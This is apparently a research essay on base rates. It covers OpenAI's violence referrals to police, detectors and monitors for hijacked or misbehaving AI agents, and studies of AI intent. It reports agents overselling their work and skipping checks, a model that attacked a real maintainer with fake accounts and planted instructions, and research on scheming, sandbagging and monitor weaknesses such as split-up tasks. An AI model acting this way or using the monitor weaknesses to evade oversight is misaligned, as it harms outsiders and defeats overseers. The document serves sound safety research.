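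Psychologists have developed structured assessments, in which a professional checks a fixed list of risk factors before judging how dangerous someone is. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of such tools covering 24,827 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. The tools designed to predict violence rated 92% of those who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. The tools were better at identifying people who were unlikely to be violent.

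Assessment seems to work better when it starts from an actual threat. Cornell, Maeng and colleagues (2018) studied 1,865 cases in which Virginia schools had assessed a student who might be a danger to others. The odds that a student would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times as high if the school's team had classed the threat as serious. This may understate the teams' skill, because they presumably did more to stop the threats they took seriously. But a school team can talk to the student, the parents and the teachers, while a reviewer at an AI company usually has only the user's chatbot account to go on.

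In 2013, Chicago police began using a list of 426 people whom software had rated, from police records, as most likely to be involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. They were on it largely because police had arrested them alongside people who were later killed. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first year. People on the list were about 50 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but they made up only three of the city's 405 homicide victims in that period, less than 1%.

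People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The department had given officers little guidance on what to do with the names, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. The extra arrests therefore don't show that the predictions were right, because the list may have led to them.

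### The numbers for a billion users

No company has published the figures needed to compare the two criteria, so this calculation relies on assumptions. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, slightly fewer than ChatGPT has, and in a year its software flags one in 1,000 of them, or a million people, for what they write about violence. Suppose also that 100 of those million people will seriously attack someone that year unless somebody stops them.

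The figure of 100 is the weakest assumption. ASIS, an association of security professionals, mentions attacks in Las Vegas in January 2025 and at a Finnish school that May by people who had used chatbots. With Tumbler Ridge and a shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT, that makes only a handful of well-known cases. But attacks on partners or relatives get much less attention, and nobody routinely checks whether the attackers had discussed them with a chatbot.

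The table compares three rules for referring people. The flexible rule's total of 800 a year roughly matches OpenAI's current rate of referrals. The other counts are invented.

| Rule for referral | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Precision | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated target, means and timing | 15 | 60 | 20% | 85 |
| Flexible criteria | 40 | 760 | 5% | 60 |
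| Refer when in doubt | 80 | 20,000 | 0.4% | 20 |

The flexible rule's precision is a poor guide to whether the change was worthwhile, because that figure includes people the old rule would have referred anyway. The change adds 25 attackers and 700 harmless people to the referrals, or 28 harmless people for each extra attacker. Under the cost rule, it is justified if missing an attacker is more than 28 times as bad as wrongly referring someone. Many people would accept that it is when lives are at stake. Moving from the flexible rule to "refer when in doubt" adds about 480 harmless people for each extra attacker.

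Both calculations assume that the police stop every attacker they hear about. If they stop only one in ten, the ratios become 280 and 4,800. The Wall Street Journal reports that police in Tumbler Ridge had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A call from OpenAI might have led them to do more, but it is far from certain that it would have prevented the attack.

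The table also gives the flexible rule more accuracy than the evidence on prediction supports. To reach 5% precision from a base rate of 100 in a million, the rule needs a likelihood ratio of more than 500. Detailed messages about a planned killing may well be that informative, since few harmless people write them. But a reviewer who relies on general signs of anger and distress, as the new criteria seem to allow, will probably have a much lower ratio.

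### What the referrals have led to

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every five million weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It is therefore unknown whether referrals have risen or fallen since the company changed its criteria.

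The total is consistent with almost any level of accuracy. If the flexible rule refers 800 people a year and catches 40% of attackers, its precision is 0.5% when there are 10 attackers among the million people flagged, and 50% when there are 1,000.

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child abuse to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. That is roughly 300 times its rate of violence referrals. US law requires companies to report child abuse material, and possessing it is already a crime, so the company doesn't have to predict what the user will do next.

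OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and the best-documented case supports this. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local officers visited the woman, who had kept many of his harassing and threatening messages. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other charges, and received eight years' probation.

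A second stage needs evidence from outside the chatbot, and the woman's messages provided it. They showed that he was harassing a real person, whatever he had meant by his words to ChatGPT. Because the police stepped in, nobody will find out whether he would have killed her.

A Brazilian case is less clear. A farmer had allegedly spent two months using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

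The Florida officers also received only the user's side of the conversation. The chatbot's replies may show that it and the user were writing a story together, or that it encouraged the plan. Marple has suggested that OpenAI is reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflects badly on its product, which would give it a reason to send less than the police need.

OpenAI plans to publish a report on violence prevention every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include. The most useful figures would be the number of referrals in which police found independent evidence of a threat, such as a weapon or a frightened victim, and the number they closed as harmless.

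### The cost of a wrong referral

If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, a wrong referral put him in custody for 54 days and cut off his contact with his son. Wrong referrals usually do less harm than that, but the police may arrive armed, having heard that the person inside is planning to kill. That is dangerous if the person is confused, frightened or suicidal. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit causes them and their families.

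Referrals also affect people who are never reported. Obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, can cause unwanted thoughts of hurting a child, which horrify the person who has them and are not a sign of intent. A parent who has such thoughts and hears that chatbot users are reported to the police may stop describing the thoughts to a chatbot, and perhaps to a doctor too. Someone planning an attack may also stop writing about it. A lower threshold for reporting could therefore make later threats harder to detect, although nobody seems to have measured this.

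The harm a report does depends heavily on what the police do with the name. An officer who checks it against existing records does little damage if the person is harmless. In June 2025 such a check might have turned up the RCMP's visits to Van Rootselaar's home, if any had happened by then. Her public posts included pictures from a gun range, and she had built a simulation of a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI, Roblox and the police each held part of the evidence. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's head of information security, says his team looks for such context before reporting a threat, including the user's posts elsewhere and whether the user has the means to carry it out.

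So a company could reasonably use a lower threshold for a quiet enquiry than for an emergency call. But it can't control which of these the police choose, and Chicago's experience suggests that officers given names without instructions may use them for other purposes.

OpenAI has also added responses that do less harm than a police referral when they are wrong. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone keeps returning to violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The company can accept much lower precision for these measures than for a referral, because a novelist flagged by mistake would be annoyed but could continue elsewhere. An attacker could do the same, as Van Rootselaar did after her ban.

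Marple wants a law requiring companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do, so that the police rather than the companies decide which threats are credible. The police have records and powers that companies lack. But the law gives banks good reason to report when in doubt, and authorities follow up few of their reports. A similar law for chatbots would push companies towards the last row of the table. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that more reports could overwhelm the police. Zadig objected that if the state required companies to search for threats, US courts might treat the companies as government agents and their searches as unconstitutional.

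### What one missed attacker can show

The attack alone can't show that OpenAI's threshold was too high, though many people concluded afterwards that it was. Any rule short of reporting everyone will miss some attackers. In the table, even "refer when in doubt" misses 20 a year. A rule that strikes the right balance between the two kinds of mistake will still sometimes miss an attacker who does terrible harm.

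To judge the threshold, OpenAI would need to count the accounts that looked like Van Rootselaar's did in June 2025 and find out what their owners went on to do. The public doesn't know how many such accounts there were. Suppose she was the only owner who attacked anybody. If there were 20 accounts, the risk for each would be about 5%, and referring them all would have sent the police to 19 harmless people. If there were 1,000, the risk would be about 0.1%, and the police would have been sent to 999 harmless people.

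Even with that count, these estimates would be very rough. One attack among 1,000 accounts is consistent with a true risk anywhere from nearly zero to about 0.6%. The estimates would also tend to be too high, because anyone who starts counting after an attack is certain to find at least one.

The misses OpenAI learns about are not a fair sample either. After the Las Vegas explosion, an OpenAI investigator looked up the dead driver's name, and the company found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. Such searches find people whose crimes make international news, but will rarely find a man who put his wife in hospital. They never find the users OpenAI was right not to report.

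For the same reason, OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the June 2025 account today is little help in judging the new criteria. It is easy to write a rule that covers one known attacker, but the rule's accuracy also depends on how many harmless people it covers, and O'Leary's letter includes no estimate of that number.

Other criticisms of OpenAI don't depend on the threshold. Van Rootselaar was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack, although OpenAI had banned her eight months earlier. The company failed to detect her second account, and a different referral rule would not have fixed that. If the plaintiffs can prove that executives overruled trained investigators to protect the company's image, that was a bad decision even if most accounts like Van Rootselaar's belong to harmless people.

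## Detecting AI agents that have been hijacked or are misbehaving

A company that monitors its own AI agents has better evidence than a reviewer reading a stranger's conversations with a chatbot. It can record everything an agent does, pause the agent during a task, or run the same task again. But it still has to find a few bad sessions among a great many ordinary ones.

A session can go wrong in two main ways. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider planted in something it read. A misbehaving agent departs from the user's wishes without outside influence, for example by skipping a required review or reporting success on a task it never finished.

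### What a monitor reads

An agent works in steps. At each step it may write out some reasoning, call a tool and receive the tool's output. A monitor can read all of this, and some monitors also read activations, the numbers the language model computes internally as it runs.

Monitors are not always more accurate when they read more of an agent's transcript. The monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor is not shown the agent's explanations because they might persuade it to allow a dangerous action, or the tool outputs because an attacker would plant instructions there. When Anthropic included both, the monitor got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the monitor saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous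 actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use with a system that reads the whole conversation, including the agents' written reasoning. This reasoning can reveal a plan before any action looks suspicious. Anthropic regards this approach as complementary to monitoring only actions, which can catch an agent that hides its plan in its written reasoning.

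Some monitors are classifiers trained on labelled sessions, some are language models acting as judges, and some measure how far a session departs from normal. Language-model judges are popular because they need no training data, but they do badly at some tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that report success when they have failed. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best judge. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a judge that classified 99% of runs as failures. Success in their customer-service tasks depended on the final state of a database. An agent may close with the same polite message whether or not it made the right changes, so checking the database is better evidence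 than reading the transcript.

### Eleven evaluations with too many attacks

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or faulty agents. In test sets that mixed good and bad sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases. None of the evaluations varied that share, six did not test the detector on data from a second source, and only one tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it.

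Nobody knows what share of real sessions attackers hijack, but it is probably small. Abbasi and colleagues therefore worked out how several detectors would perform if the share were between 1% and 10%. The table shows their results for AgentDrift, the synthetic collection described earlier. The last column extends the calculation to one hijack in 1,000 sessions.

| Detector | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
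|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Small neural network reading the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.879, the logistic regression would produce about 12 false flags for every true one if 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked. It would flag about 203 sessions, and only 15 of them would be hijacks.

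Precision also depended heavily on which kinds of harmless sessions the test included. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table comes from a test in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. A company whose agents often send files to outside addresses at their users' request might see lower precision.

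### New tools and a second benchmark

Companies keep giving their agents new tools. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid some or all of the tool names from the detectors during the test. With every name hidden, the neural network's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.67 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. With about half hidden, both detectors that used tool names had already lost their advantage over a simpler one that ignored them. Hiding some names during training as well kept the false-positive rate between 5% and 7%.

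When trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo's recorded agent runs, the detectors did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the hijacks in AgentDojo were detectable.

One detector based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, but its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.52, close to chance. It had probably learned accidental differences between AgentDrift's hijacked and ordinary sessions. In the training data, "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary sessions and under 5% of hijacked ones because of how a language model had generated them. AgentDojo has similar clues, with five fixed phrases that appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones. A detector can score almost perfectly on either collection by learning such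 clues, but real attackers have no reason to provide them.

AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither collection, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, perhaps because it judges actions and depends less on a dataset's wording. At a 2% attack rate, most of its flags would still be false, with a precision of 9.6% using Llama and 32% using Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 32% is uncertain (95% interval 20% to 59%) because the test had only 392 harmless sessions. Meta, which developed AlignmentCheck, had tested the tool's instructions on AgentDojo, so both precision figures may be too high.

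Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for testing such detectors:

- Report precision at a fixed threshold and at stated attack rates, alongside the AUROC.
- State which harmless sessions the test used, and give the false-positive rate for each kind.
- Report how many of the tools in the test also appeared in training, and include a test with many new ones.
- Set thresholds without using the test data, and train detectors to cope with unknown tools.
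- Compare the detector with a simple word-based one, and alter any clues that an attacker controls.
- When a detector fails on a new benchmark, check whether the same design can succeed after training there.
- Test ready-made monitors in the same way, using the decision rule they were released with.

They also advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts. Their study covers only one pair of benchmarks. Its attackers did not adapt to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better against these designs.

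### A correct flag at the wrong time

These detectors scored only finished sessions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether monitors can flag an attack at the right moment. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, nearly all completed by a language model. Some involve planted instructions, and in others the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent.

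Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window" that opens when an agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email in message 14, commits to sending it in message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker in message 68. The harm window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. Flagging message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and by message 71 the attacker would already have the data.

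The table gives results for the split-up tasks, with the language model Gemma 4 as the monitor and at most 10% of harmless sessions flagged.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful sessions flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 78% | 33% |
| The intent behind all the tasks so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, read in context | 94% | 43% |
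| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The monitor that found the most harmful sessions was also the worst at flagging them at the right time. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often when the agent was taking a preparatory step that was harmless by itself.

Some of these early flags may be useful. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window opened raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. The window's exact position is also uncertain because language models chose where it opened. When two of them labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time. However, the timing scores in the table's last column are somewhat too high because they use the best threshold for the test data. Choosing thresholds beforehand lowered them by about 12 points on average.

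Planted instructions were much easier to catch in time. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action in context flagged 99.7% of these attacks, and its first flag fell inside the window in 95% of them. But the monitor that judged the intent behind the tasks had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Testing that monitor only on split-up tasks would not have revealed this weakness.

The monitors also flagged some transcripts in which the agent refused the request at the point where it would otherwise have done something harmful. Most of the language models tested flagged 28–48% of these transcripts, even when judging only the agent's actions. These flags are false alarms if the company wants to stop agents from doing harm, but they may be useful if it is looking for abusive users.

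A 10% false-positive rate is high for a monitor of real traffic. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and a monitor caught 94% of the harmful sessions at this rate, fewer than 1% of the sessions it flagged would be harmful, regardless of when it flagged them.

### Looking for behaviour nobody has described

Anomaly detection might catch kinds of misbehaviour that trained detectors and judges aren't instructed to look for. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector from the activations of agents that had completed their tasks, and scored each new run by its most unusual step. The detector had an AUROC of 0.787. Counting the steps alone gave 0.716, because failing agents in these tests tended to take more steps. After they adjusted for the length of the transcript, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.679. Of the 660 runs in the test, 596 had failed, so flagging every run would have given a precision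 of 90%. They conclude that precision would be low where failures are rare, and that the detector should be used only to choose which runs people review first.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that instead looks for behaviour that is common in one group of agents and rare in others. The tool uses a language model to summarise each action without project-specific details, places similar actions close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the rest. A person then reads a few actions from each highlighted area and decides whether they are a problem.

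The tool found a fault in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite missing code. The model MiniMax-M2.5 was copying the original code from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. A language-model judge might have missed the copying, because Claude Opus 4.6 described the same sort of copying on another benchmark as routine until the researchers told it what the problem was.

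Across three tests, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggestions found the first confirmed case of misbehaviour after reviewing 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 when choosing actions at random. Zhong and colleagues do not report precision or recall, because the tool only suggests what to read and a person decides whether it shows misbehaviour.

Misbehaviour was fairly common in these tests, making up 1.1% of actions even in the hardest of the three, so a random search there needed to check about 91 actions to find a case. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and that the method loses its advantage if every group misbehaves equally often. The method therefore suits widespread cheating better than a single act of sabotage.

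### Blocking one action at a time

Claude Code's monitor checks risky actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic has published its rate of wrongful blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. A quick first check, told to block when in doubt, wrongly blocked 8.5% of the calls. A second check, which reasons before deciding, reviews only the calls the first one blocked, and this lowered the rate to 0.4%.

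The second check also released some dangerous actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true share could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not have wanted anything permanently deleted.

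A monitor that checks every action has many chances to make a mistake. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate is 0.4%, a session with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at the same false-positive rate, wrongful blocks alone would account for that 10% if the average session had about 26 checked actions.

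*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes the same difficulty. In the paper's test, a monitor read activations throughout 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Language models that judged each whole session once raised fewer false flags than the monitor, although the two tests are not fully comparable.

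Wrongful blocks in Claude Code do little harm because the agent receives the reason for each block and usually finds another way. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Under the cost rule, such a monitor can be worth using even if most of its blocks are wrong.

The usual alternative is to ask the user to approve each action, and users approve 97% of these requests. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had answered more than 50 requests, only about 5% refused, much as radiologists and baggage screeners miss more when targets are rare. People might be more careful with their own files than in a test environment, but the gap between the testers and the monitor is very large.

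### Common faults and rare sabotage

The best public data on how often coding agents misbehave come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce. It covers about 8,600 real sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Transluce used a language model to search the sessions for "overselling", which means giving the user a false or overconfident account of the work, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening or skipping a check on the work without the user's permission.

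| Behaviour | Public sessions | Severe cases in public sessions | Transluce's sessions | Severe cases in Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Severe cases included agents that added unreviewed code to a project's main version or invented a human approval. The often-quoted figure of about 2% for each behaviour applies only to the public sessions. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in those sessions, possibly because that user's projects had unusually detailed review rules for an agent to break. Without that user's cases, the rate would be about 1%.

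The judge was Claude Opus 5. Another model drafted its instructions from descriptions and examples, and people revised them. The researchers ran the judge on 100 random sessions, read cases it had marked as severe, compared its verdicts with a small set labelled by hand, and rewrote the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

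These checks were mainly meant to prevent false flags, which matter a lot at this base rate. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless sessions as severe, about half of its severe verdicts would be wrong. But 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour, very few to tune a judge on. The checks also provide little information about severe cases that the judge missed. It was told to mark a case as severe only on strong evidence, and the researchers found that lies by omission were especially hard to spot, so the true rates could be higher.

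The base-rate problem is mild for common faults and severe for rare ones. The next table shows the results of running a hypothetical detector on a million sessions at each base rate. The detector catches 80% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The first three base rates come from the public sessions, and the last is invented.

| Behaviour | Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
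|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 277,600 | 6,530 | 98% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 117,600 | 8,530 | 93% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 15,200 | 9,810 | 61% |
| Deliberate sabotage | 0.001% | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

For overselling, the company's main problem would be the number of true flags. Its staff could not read 277,600 sessions, but its software could run the tests directly instead of relying on the agent's report. The company could also measure the detector's accuracy well, because a few hundred random sessions would include plenty of examples of overselling.

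For sabotage, the same detector would flag eight true cases and 10,000 false ones. A precision of 50% would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 125,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that a detector meets this standard would take about 375,000 harmless sessions without a false flag. A large AI company has enough traffic for that, but it would probably have to stage sabotage to measure how often the detector misses it. Even a confirmed case would not show whether the model had intended any harm.

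### What zero alerts can show

OpenAI has reported on far more sessions than any of these studies. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, which staff reviewed, and many of these came from deliberate tests. No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level, which covers serious problems such as coherent scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own aims.

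If there were 30 million runs, the absence of any top-level alerts suggests that the monitor raises one less than once in 10 million runs. False alerts at that level must be at least as rare, so a first alert would deserve to be taken seriously. If the monitor catches half of all scheming, such an alert would multiply the odds of scheming by at least five million.

The absence of alerts is much weaker evidence of how much scheming there was, because the monitor may have missed some. If it catches half of all scheming runs, there could have been up to about four among the 30 million without any alert, at 95% confidence. If it catches 1%, there could have been up to about 300. If scheming agents can reliably make their work look harmless, the absence of alerts sets no upper limit. These estimates also assume that each scheming run has an independent chance of being caught, but a model that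 went unnoticed once would probably go unnoticed again in the same way.

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is some evidence that it catches the kind of misbehaviour people notice, but the comparison leaves out any misbehaviour that both the employees and the monitor missed. The share of staged attacks that the monitor missed would be more informative.

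A period without incidents is also weak evidence of how the next model will behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that had misbehaved in ways the company's earlier tests had not revealed. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but led to results that nobody would have approved. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, so nobody could tell from their records what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI paused access to the new model and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When the company repeated a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

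## Inferring what an AI model intends from what it does

A monitor can correctly flag a harmful action by an AI agent without showing why the agent did it. In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave several models a hacking exercise and access to the live internet. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those runs, out of 43 attempts with its cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

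In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that the attack caused no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that when the institute first disclosed the incident, its researchers did not yet know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

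### Four explanations of one attack

A model's intent can mean the outcome its behaviour keeps favouring when circumstances change, whether or not the model has a mind. The main explanations of the attack lead to different predictions about which outcome that is.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake: the model took the maintainer for part of the exercise | Give it clear evidence that the maintainer is a real outsider | The attack stops |
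| Role-play or a cue: something in the prompt suggested the attack | Remove the cue, or keep the same conflict in a dull setting | The attack stops, or an equally odd choice appears in the dull setting |
| Pursuit of a high score | Change what the model believes its grader rewards | Behaviour follows the grader |
| A stable harmful goal | Remove any benefit to the task or score | The harm continues, at least where the model expects to get away with it |

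The explanations can overlap. A model that has learned to finish tasks regardless of the consequences may also be quick to accept a mistaken belief that lets it carry on.

### The lesson from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim, until he analysed recordings of the sessions and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim's signs.

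Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK institute, argue that claims of scheming also often rest on anecdotes. In one famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

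Summerfield and colleagues also found that some studies had weak controls. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after the researchers told them to. This result can't distinguish scheming from following instructions. Other studies gave a model a goal to achieve "at all costs" and then an unethical way to achieve it. Summerfield and colleagues propose testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, the menacing plot adds no evidence of scheming.

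Researchers who study scheming have a partial defence, since at least one team limited its claims. After its model concealed insider trading in a simulated company, the team called the case only an "existence proof" and said it did not show how likely the behaviour was in practice. One example is enough to prove that a model is capable of something, but not to estimate a likelihood ratio.

Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the objection that any sign of scheming should count because scheming would be so dangerous. They reply that the stakes should not affect how people assess the evidence. A potential catastrophe can still justify precautions, even if scheming is improbable.

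### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the "mistake" explanation by rerunning the worst attack. When an agent's record of a task grows too long, the model condenses it into a summary and continues from there. They condensed the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then edited the summary.

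The model's own summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, which could have acted as a cue. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Another model simulated the tools' replies, so nothing reached the internet. They also asked Mythos 5 directly about the same summaries.

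With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared a further one, in all 25 replays, which implies a true rate of at least 89% at 95% confidence. When the summary also contained a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model continued in 3 of 25 replays, which implies a true rate between about 3% and 31%.

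If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about the maintainer, the clarifications should have stopped the attack, but they only corrected its answers. The attack didn't depend on the misleading words in the summary either, although the surrounding exercise still called for hacking something. Attacks fell sharply after a direct prohibition, which counts against a fixed aim of harming the maintainer. The results best fit a model that pursues its task by any route that isn't plainly forbidden, and sometimes by a forbidden one.

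Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's justifications as a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the actual year. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless errors should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

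One-sided errors might instead come from a general expectation, usually correct, that everything in a hacking exercise is staged. But that wouldn't easily explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often the longer it worked, without new evidence that the maintainer was.

Four other incidents look more like mistakes, at least at the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. But according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning in one of these incidents was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed that case, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

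Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. In one comparison, six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, and it was clear in only three models when they were asked just whether the maintainer was real. Questioning a model is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

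These experiments avoid several of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues identified, because they changed the evidence step by step and counted the results. They still rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour. One of the models tested, Claude Opus 5, also classified the results.

### Siding with the grader or the user

The replays did not vary what Mythos 5 believed the exercise rewarded, so they could not directly test whether it was pursuing a score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran such a test on OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Three of them had also written a paper on scheming that Summerfield and colleagues criticised.

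During training, a grader (usually software) scores a model's answers. A model that aims to please the grader behaves like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developers wanted. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

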